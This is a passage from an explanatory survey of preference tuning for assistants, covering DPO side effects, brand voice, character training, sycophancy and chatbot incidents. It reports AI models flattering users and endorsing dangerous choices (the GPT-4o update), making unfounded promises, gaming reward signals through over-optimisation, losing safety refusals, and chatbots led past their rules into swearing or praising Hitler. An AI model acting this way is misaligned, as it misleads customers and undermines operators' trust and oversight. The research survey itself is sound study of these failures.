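This is strong evidence that displacement can undo safety training, but weak evidence about how often it does, because the dataset was tiny and the researchers chose the largest learning rate at which training remained stable. Displacement occurred even though all the answers came from the models themselves, so training on a model's own answers does not reliably prevent it.

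### Filtering pairs or adding imitation

The researchers compared three remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the preferred answer's probability. The second replaces the data with "gold" pairs, in which people labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as a harmful reply. The third keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability.

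| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked best on refusals even though the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability, presumably because other refusals gained it. Developers should check what the model writes, because a drop in log-probability doesn't always mean the answers got worse. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs after filtering worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

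These remedies may be counterproductive for ordinary chat, where Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Plain DPO scored 9.4%. Filtering the pairs by CHES score lowered this to 8.1% when 90% were kept and 6.2% when half were kept. Adding an SFT term to every pair lowered it to 4.3%. They did not test refusals, so their results are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues.

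Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings and then trains the model to imitate the preferred answers in the close pairs. It scored 14.4%, but did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another set of chat questions. Raising the cutoff for a close pair from 0.5 to 1 rating point reduced its 14.4% score to 6.5%, below that of plain DPO.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also object to discarding close pairs. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model, checks whether each one raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and combines the results into an update. A change that makes both answers less likely fails this test, though it can still improve DPO's loss.

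Other researchers attribute the problem to the downward push on dispreferred answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely answer moves probability from most other answers to the most likely one. Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. One large training step that only pushes C down changes them to about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. Most of A's gain comes from B, which may be the preferred answer, because C had little probability to lose. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but once two long answers diverge, their tokens follow different text and the two pushes no longer cancel neatly.

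Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply and uses a training algorithm that avoids them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance. Removing the downward push altogether could hurt generalisation, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

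The jacket pair carries a similar risk. Both answers refuse the return, so a model trained only on such pairs might shift probability towards "Of course! I've approved a full refund." This is an extrapolation from the refusal experiment, which used unsafe requests, but the risk complicates the earlier advice to match the two answers closely. A shop could add pairs in which the dispreferred answer grants the refund, much as the gold pairs contrast refusals with harmful replies.

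### Longer answers

Chen and colleagues define verbosity as a tendency to write longer answers without a corresponding improvement in quality. It usually starts with the preference data. If judges tend to choose longer answers, whether for their content or their length, a model can fit many of those choices by learning to write more.

DPO makes it easy to widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers through length, because a completion's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A 200-token answer then has a log-ratio of 4, and a 50-token answer has a log-ratio of 1. If the longer answer is preferred, the gap has grown by 3 without the model learning anything about courtesy. SimPO averages over tokens instead, which removes this shortcut but not a preference for length in the data.

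Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward on new summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length predicted the reward much better for the smallest model than for the other two, and better when a high β held the policy close to the reference model during training. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, learns the simplest feature first. If so, a shop's assistant trained with a high β could learn to write longer replies before it learns much about courtesy.

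Judges may also prefer longer answers during evaluation. A length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model of the judge's choices to estimate how often an answer would win if both answers were equally long. This correction can reverse a result. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a dataset of 7,000 pairs, DPO had a higher raw win rate than SimPO, 12.2% against 5.8%, but after length control SimPO led by 7.1% to 2.9%. DPO raised the starting model's raw win rate but lowered its length-controlled win rate.

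A model's length-corrected win rate can rise without its answers getting shorter, as Chen and colleagues point out. Pang and colleagues credit MixDPO's imitation stage with counteracting overly long responses because the corrected win rate rose. But on UltraFeedback, MixDPO's raw win rate was 36.7%, far above the corrected 14.4%, which suggests that length still helped it considerably. Counting the words in replies to a fixed set of prompts would show whether the imitation stage shortens them.

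A length penalty during training is only a partial solution. Rafailov and colleagues tried one on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It improved the length-corrected results, but performance still deteriorated when the policy moved too far from the reference model.

### Less variety

The objective that RLHF and DPO share causes some loss of variety. In the example with three replies to the jacket question, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raised the polite reply's share from 44% to 79%. With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the reply with the highest reward. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse, because the policy then does not reflect the tastes of any minority of judges.

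The squeezing effect can reduce variety further. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that penalising unlikely sequences sharpens the model's whole output distribution. The model may then stop producing alternatives that no judge disliked.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured variety while testing whether tuning carries over to new material. Starting from untuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, they compared SFT with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They tested three changes of material: from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence.

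They also tried pseudo-labelling, which needs no human judgments of the new material. A larger "teacher" model answers each new prompt. Its answer becomes the preferred completion, and the dataset's original answer becomes the dispreferred one. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries against human-written ones.

To measure variety, the researchers drew 16 summaries from Llama for each of 500 prompts. They used another model to estimate how similar in meaning the 16 summaries were, and defined semantic diversity as 1 minus the average similarity, so identical summaries would score zero.

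| Llama's training | Win rate on Reddit (%) | Win rate on news (%) | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.46 |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.24 |
| SFT and DPO on the teacher's news summaries | 95.8 | 78.5 | 0.07–0.08 |
| SFT and GRPO on the teacher's news summaries | 87.2 | 80.2 | 0.25 |

DPO on Reddit roughly halved diversity, and DPO on the teacher's summaries nearly eliminated it. GRPO preserved more with the same teacher and did slightly better on news. The researchers suggest that GRPO benefits from learning on its own samples while a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. Diversity also depends on the SFT data. Imitating a mixture of Reddit and news summaries gave a diversity score of 0.31 without preference tuning.

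Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned model had picked up the teacher's habits. Some summaries of unrelated articles began with "The article discusses" and continued with what "the author" argues or recommends. An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of the tuned model's summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's and 0.2% of the human ones. The judge did not penalize the pattern, so the win rates did not reveal it. A brand voice may require some uniformity, but this method would produce the teacher's voice rather than the company's.

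Karouzos and colleagues also describe DPO as over-specialising, because its win rate fell by 31.8 points from Reddit to news, compared with 3.8 for GRPO trained on Reddit. But GRPO's drop was smaller mainly because it did much worse than DPO on Reddit. On news, DPO and GRPO had almost the same win rates, at 58.1% and 58.8%.

In a subtler failure on the cooking task, models tuned on engineering questions explained how to roast a turkey in an engineer's manner, and the judge still rated the answers helpful. When the judge was told to penalise the wrong style, DPO's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. A general judge can therefore miss an answer's unsuitable tone when its content is competent.

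An automatic moderation tool rated 95.6% of Olmo's replies to requests about violence as safe after SFT on the teacher's answers. Adding DPO on the same data reduced this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause, but the researchers did not measure it, and DPO caused no comparable drop for Llama.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. If training optimises the score too strongly, the policy learns to produce completions that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

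Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained the three Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and the SLiC loss at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Larger models degraded less, and IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

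A formula from earlier work on reward models fitted these win rates well:

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constants a and b depend on the setup. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, or a KL divergence of about 7.4, and moving further makes the answers worse.

DPO's training metrics do not show when the model's performance has peaked. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a model's win rate and either its loss or the share of preference pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly. So a developer has to pause training at intervals and have someone judge newly generated answers.

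They say the decline occurs because DPO's loss does not stop probability from moving to replies that nobody has judged, the weakness that Xu and colleagues demonstrated with three answers. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO overfits its training data, whereas RLHF has a different problem, producing unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates. The distinction is useful because a better reward model would help only RLHF. But ordinary overfitting usually comes from training on the same examples repeatedly, and Rafailov and colleagues observed the decline before their models had trained on every pair once.

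Later work has tried to control the decline without a reward model. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the strength of the KL penalty for each pair and reports better peak performance than DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights the fixed data so that it resembles what the current policy would write. In its summarisation tests with β at 0.01, all but one of the earlier methods over-optimised, while the reweighted version of DPO did not.

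## Shaping conversational tone

Developers have used preference tuning to change the tone of text since they first applied it to language models. Changing the tone often changes the content too, a problem in both the earliest experiments and today's assistants.

### The first experiments on style

In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to reward "positive and happy" continuations of book passages in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in another. They adjusted β during training to keep the policy's KL divergence from the original model at 10 for sentiment and 6 for description. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical 24-token continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the tuned model as under the original.

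One published example begins with three people walking up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with routine greetings and questions. In all three continuations from the model tuned for happiness, the officer smiles at the visitors. The tuned model made the passage happier by changing what happened in it. A shop's AI assistant that did the same might tell customers that the returns policy is more generous than it is.

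Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score well on a classifier that separated positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices in 77% of passages, so the review classifier was a poor guide to what people found happy in fiction. Collecting new choices as the model changed made little difference: the model trained on a fixed set won 50% of comparisons on sentiment and 48% on description against one trained on new choices. A fixed set may therefore be enough for a simple matter of style, although the texts in these tests were only about a sentence long, and new choices did help when the task was summarizing.

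Rafailov and colleagues also used sentiment for their first test of DPO. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews, then gave it the opening of a review and tuned it to continue positively. Instead of human judges, they used a sentiment classifier, and the preferred continuation in each pair was the one it scored as more likely to be positive. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and every 100 steps they measured the average classifier score and the tuned model's distance from the reference model.

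DPO scored highest at every distance. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier's actual scores instead of a learned reward model. It also beat a model trained only to imitate the preferred continuations, which makes this a controlled comparison of preference tuning and SFT for one kind of style. However, the same classifier labeled the pairs and scored the results, and no person read the reviews. Ziegler and colleagues' 77% result shows how much a classifier's scores for positive writing can differ from readers' judgments.

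### A brand voice from 500 synthetic pairs

OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) applies DPO to a brand voice. In its example, a fictional company called Good Vibes Corp wants its customer assistant to sound friendly and enthusiastic.

The data came from ten customer questions, such as when an order would arrive. GPT-4.1 mini, the model that OpenAI later tuned, wrote 49 related questions for each, making 500 in all. It then answered every question twice, under two system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins. One was to be an "outrageously friendly" support agent, and the other was to be terse, with no empathy or politeness. The friendly answer was always the preferred one.

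For the question about the order, the preferred reply begins "Hey there, awesome friend!" and contains four emojis. The other reply is "Provide your order number for delivery status." Both ask for the order number, so they differ mostly in tone. In the training data, OpenAI replaced the two system prompts with a neutral one that only described the model as a customer-support assistant, so the model had to learn to use the friendly voice without an instruction.

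OpenAI trained on 400 pairs, going through them twice in batches of eight with β at 0.1, which comes to 100 updates. It kept 50 pairs for monitoring the training and 50 for the final test. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored replies to the test questions from 0 to 4:

| Score | What the judge looked for |
|---|---|
| 4 | Several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamation marks, with clear empathy and proactive help |
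| 3 | At least one sign of enthusiasm and a warm tone |
| 2 | Polite and positive, without obvious enthusiasm |
| 1 | Correct and businesslike, with little warmth |
| 0 | Rude, negative or unhelpful |

The average rose by 0.45, from 2.525 to 2.975. The model had moved from between "pleasant" and "energetic" to almost exactly "energetic".

The guide shows how the model replied to one customer before and after training. The customer asked whether they could upgrade to faster delivery while their package was still being processed. The untuned model answered that this depended on the store's policies and suggested contacting customer service. The tuned model greeted the customer, said it would be happy to help and added that there was "a good chance we can upgrade your delivery speed". The new reply is shorter, warmer and written in the company's voice. It is also more optimistic, though the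 model had no information about the company's delivery rules. The friendly replies in the training data probably contained many similar assurances, since GPT-4.1 mini wrote them with no policies to consult.

OpenAI presents the example as an illustration of the mechanics and recommends thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for real projects. The example is weak evidence that DPO can teach a brand voice, because the judge rewarded the same trait that OpenAI had used to build the pairs and did not check accuracy. An answer full of emojis could earn a 4 even if its tone was inappropriate for the customer's message.

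The test questions were also very alike. The published code generates the questions in order, grouped by the original ten, and uses the last 50 for the test, so 49 of the 50 should be variations on one question about faster shipping. One reported average is 2.525, which fifty whole-number scores cannot produce, so the judge must have given some fractional scores or the average covered fewer replies.

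The most important omission is a comparison with simpler methods. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the preferred replies itself after a one-sentence instruction, so Good Vibes Corp could have gotten the same voice by putting that sentence in its system prompt. Training may still be worthwhile if it makes the voice more consistent or saves the cost of a long prompt, but OpenAI tested neither. It also did not try SFT on the friendly replies, which the guide recommends doing before DPO.

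### Why providers recommend SFT first

OpenAI argues that running SFT before DPO keeps training stable and reduces overfitting, because the model already favours the right kind of reply and DPO can make smaller changes. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* "strongly" recommends the same order, with one or two passes of SFT over the preferred replies. Google says SFT teaches the model to write the preferred kind of reply, and preference tuning then widens the gap in likelihood between preferred and dispreferred replies.

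Neither company publishes measurements to support this advice, but it fits the way DPO works. Suppose the friendly reply to the delivery question has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −120 under the untuned model, while the blunt reply has −25. DPO could shift the difference by 10 in favor of the friendly reply either by raising that reply to −110, which is still extremely unlikely, or by lowering the blunt reply to −35. Both changes would reduce the loss by the same amount, and neither guarantees that the assistant will write in the friendly voice. SFT trains directly on the friendly reply and might raise its log-probability to −60.

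OpenAI's sample is consistent with this account. After DPO without SFT, the reply about faster delivery was friendlier but had none of the emojis that fill the training example. One reply is weak evidence, but the account also fits Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, described earlier, in which DPO produced more safe replies when fine-tuning on safe answers came first.

Together AI, a company that hosts and tunes models, describes DPO as most effective for refining a model that already works, and recommends SFT first when the training data differ substantially from the text the model originally learned from. By that standard, a bank that wants slightly warmer replies might skip SFT, but a game company that wants its model to talk like a pirate should start with it.

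### Which services still offer it

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company began winding down its fine-tuning service on May 7, 2026, when it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so developers can no longer count on running the Good Vibes example as published.

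Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* page lists three models for DPO. OpenAI scheduled the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, for shutdown on October 23, 2026, along with all its tuned versions. A company that tunes a hosted model should keep its preference pairs, because it will eventually have to tune another model to its brand voice.

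Several other providers still support preference tuning:

- Microsoft offers DPO on its Foundry platform. It added the GPT-4.1 family in June 2025, as AliciaFrame (2025), in *June Fine-Tuning Updates*, announced on the company's blog. A Microsoft training exercise, Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide*, uses GPT-4.1 mini to correct the tone of an assistant that recommends hiking trails.
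- Google offers it for Gemini models. Google's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* names the 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models, and a code example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- Amazon offers DPO for its own Nova models, and AWS, its cloud division, lists adjusting tone and style among the uses. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) extends DPO to more open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and several versions of Qwen.
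- Together AI also runs DPO jobs and reports the KL divergence from the reference model, which OpenAI's example does not track.

The providers' recommended settings differ. Google Cloud suggests a β between 0.01 and 0.5, and advises leaving its defaults unchanged for a first attempt. OpenAI accepts values up to 2 and suggests starting around 1, yet uses 0.1 for Good Vibes Corp. A developer who changes provider should therefore expect to search for good settings again.

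Another limitation of OpenAI's service is that it trains only on the final reply in each example. A brand voice may hold up in the first answer but slip by the tenth, and pairs built from opening questions contain no examples of that slip.

### Training a character from written principles

A brand voice covers only part of how an assistant behaves. Developers at the large AI companies also shape traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, a process known as character training, but they do not publish their full methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version. They trained three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one. The method has three stages:

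1. The researchers write a "constitution" for the persona, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's list includes a willingness to tease gently.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO treats the larger model's answers as preferred, with β at 0.1, a small imitation term and an extra KL penalty.
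3. The tuned model writes about itself in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a biography, and holds conversations with itself. SFT on 12,000 of these texts completes the training.

In the second stage, the dispreferred answers are the student model's own ordinary answers, so training pushes it away from its usual behavior. This is an advantage over OpenAI's example, where the pairs pushed GPT-4.1 mini away from an artificial rudeness it seldom showed. However, GLM wrote all the preferred answers, so the pairs also contrast GLM's general habits with the student's.

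Maiya and colleagues tested whether a model had taken on a persona or was only acting it out when asked. They gave each model 500 prompts with added instructions to stop role-playing and answer naturally, and a classifier then predicted the persona from each reply. When only a system prompt had set the persona, the model often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, another alternative to tuning, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state as it writes. It preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The tuned models kept their personas best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

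In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the tuned model had to reply. The first two rows below give the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the classifier recognises more of the personas correctly. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers to the first test's 500 prompts more coherent than those from another method.

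| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The personas therefore persisted after an instruction to drop them and after an earlier reply in the wrong voice. Both are fairly mild pressure compared with a user spending an hour trying to provoke an assistant into abusive, off-brand replies.

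The coherence results deserve less confidence. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that wrote the preferred answers, and AI judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. This could have inflated the wins over system prompts, and even with any inflation, Gemma's win is within the margin of error. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and suggest using human raters.

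The comparison with DPO alone is fairer, since both versions learned from GLM, but the full method also had 12,000 more training texts. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether the same amount of other in-character text would have worked as well, or train a model only to imitate GLM's in-character answers. Their results favour training over prompting for a persistent voice, but do not show how much of the benefit comes from the preference comparisons.

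To measure changes in character, they used a system prompt that told each model to adopt one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, without saying which it had chosen. GLM judged which trait the reply showed, and they ranked the traits from 25,000 of these judgments, much as chess players are ranked from their results. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models had become much more alike, though some of that similarity may come from their shared teacher.

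Small differences in a constitution noticeably changed the model's behaviour. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's interests first, while the "loving" one offers validation and gentle support. Both made Llama less inclined to choose traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona also favoured ethical traits and was less sycophantic, whereas the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. A company may therefore get a different assistant if its guidelines ask for "supportive" replies rather than "candid and kind" ones.

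### Why raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is the main risk in tuning for a pleasant tone, because people tend to like being agreed with. An assistant may accept a user's mistaken opinion, abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or praise bad work, all of which can feel friendlier than a correction.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed up in 2023 by testing five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and found that all five were sycophantic. They also found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a truthful one.

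Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model much more likely to agree with users. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.4 and gives it 88% of the time. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard published a formal analysis of this kind of amplification in 2026.

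Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, besides preference tuning, instruction tuning (a form of SFT) and larger model size also increased sycophancy on questions of opinion. Sycophancy can also enter preference data in ways other than raters' bias. In Blank and colleagues' experiment on neutral pairs, described earlier, the model became more sycophantic although the researchers found no pair that rewarded it.

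### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished doing so for free users by April 30.

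OpenAI attributed the change to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this signal had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the assistant could reply candidly or with flattery.

| Reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
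|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Users' ratings | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Main signal plus a tenth of users' ratings | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Main signal plus half of users' ratings | 2.0 | 2.5 |

At a low weight, the new signal doesn't change which reply scores higher, but at a higher weight it reverses the order even though the main signal hasn't changed. Thumbs ratings are especially prone to this problem because users give them immediately, on replies about their own plans and ideas. Someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may rate the reply highly months before the business fails.

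OpenAI also admitted that it had not tested adequately for sycophancy before the release and had gone ahead despite misgivings from some of its own testers. Its account is credible because the company had access to the training process and little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. But OpenAI has not released an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

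The episode is a reason for caution about KTO, which can learn directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A shop that trains its assistant this way would reward replies that please customers in the moment, such as a promise to refund a late return. Before training, staff could check the highly rated replies against the shop's policies and remove those that made false promises.

### Warmth and factual errors

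Raters' preference for agreement only partly explains why warm models make more errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that a warm style can increase errors even when models are trained with SFT instead of preference tuning, so no rater rewards agreement.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used GPT-2 to measure how much more likely each reply was after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". They then tested the models on questions with verifiable answers.

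| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical reasoning | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. Across all the tests, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.

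The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. It was 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when they combined a false belief with an emotion. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested in several ways whether warmth itself was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but correcting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from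 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This check is the most convincing because it shows that fine-tuning on rewritten conversations did not cause the damage by itself.

Another possible explanation is that rewriting replies to sound warmer softened their corrections a little, and the models learned to do the same. This makes little difference to developers, since anyone who asks another model to make replies warmer runs the same risk.

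Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised error rates, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than with training. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. A company therefore cannot avoid the problem simply by using prompts instead of training.

It is less clear whether DPO on warm and cool replies has the same effect, though benchmark results offer some indirect evidence. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability except in the malicious persona, but their TruthfulQA figures are more mixed. With the loving persona, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, a drop several times the margin of error, while Llama's hardly changed and Gemma's rose by about three points. Warmth may not have caused Qwen's drop, because its score also fell to 47.9% with the flourishing persona, which has instructions to be candid.

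Tone and accuracy evidently need separate tests. In OpenAI's example, the judge measured only enthusiasm, so a rise in false assurances would not have affected the score. A shop could take questions that its assistant answers correctly, add a customer's mistaken belief or an expression of distress, and compare the assistant's error rates on them before and after tuning.

### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

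In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried one of the earliest remedies for sycophancy. They fine-tuned models on a small set of synthetic examples that taught them to disagree with users' incorrect statements. This reduced sycophancy on new prompts without lowering scores on general benchmarks. In 2024, another group reduced sycophancy by tuning fewer than 4% of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with limited effect on the model's other abilities.

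Shapira, Benade and Procaccia derived a correction to the reward that penalises unjustified agreement. This correction addresses the amplification directly, but a developer who uses it must be able to tell unjustified agreement from justified agreement, because an assistant that disagreed with correct customers to avoid flattering them would be no improvement.

Researchers have also reduced sycophancy in particular settings by changing the prompt, either rewording a user's assertion as a question or asking the model to commit to an answer before anyone challenges it. A shop's software could reword assertions automatically, turning "I have 60 days to return this, right?" into "How many days does a customer have to return this?" before passing the message to the model.

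Some companies now publish measurements of behavior such as sycophancy when they release new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. That is a large improvement, but the comparison is between two whole models, so it doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

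A developer who wants a warm assistant can apply this work most directly by adding pairs in which both replies are warm but only one is right. If a customer insists that the shop allows 60 days for returns, the preferred reply could be "I'm sorry for the confusion, but it's 30 days," and the rejected reply could be "You're right, I'm so sorry! You have 60 days." Blank and colleagues' results suggest having the same model write both replies. The studies described here did not test this exact recipe, but it resembles Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples, recast as comparisons, and gives the model examples of being courteous without giving in.

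## Brand safety and hostile prompts

The term "brand safety" comes from advertising, where it means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could damage its reputation. Google's help page for advertisers, *Brand suitability*, reserves the term for content that no advertiser wants to appear beside, and uses "brand suitability" for content that some advertisers accept and others avoid.

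An assistant speaks in the company's name, so damaging content can come from the company itself. The usual failures are profanity, insults, disparaging the company, political statements, off-topic answers and unauthorised promises. Almost no company wants its assistant to insult customers, so public safety datasets can supply examples of insults and threats. But each company has to decide what counts as off-topic or too political.

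The deployer's interests can conflict with the customer's. Suppose a jacket has a faulty zip, and the law lets the customer return it after the shop's 30-day return period ends. A reply that mentions only the 30-day policy would save the shop money, but a manager who marked that reply as preferred would be training the assistant to hide something the customer needs to know.

False statements can also lead to disputes. The University of Sydney (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a policy that did not exist. The airline refused to honour it and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and found for the customer. The ruling gives companies more reason to train against false promises than against convenient omissions.

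### Two incidents with different causes

In January 2024, the musician Ashley Beauchamp could not get parcel company DPD's chatbot to put him through to a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that, at Beauchamp's request, the chatbot then wrote a poem about how useless it was, and that it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. It said it had a rule against swearing, then swore when he asked it to. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

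Preference tuning could plausibly have prevented this, because the chatbot was doing what a customer asked and training pairs could have taught it to decline such requests. But DPD did not explain in its statement what the update had changed. If the update replaced the model, any earlier tuning would have been lost. Tuning would also not have fixed the original problem, which was that the chatbot could not help a customer with a missing parcel.

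Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any provocation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. An update the night before had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. By testing the instructions separately, xAI traced the behaviour to three of them:

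- Speak bluntly, even if that offends "people who are politically correct".
- Work out how a post is written and what it is responding to, and match its tone in the reply.
- Reply like a human and keep it engaging.

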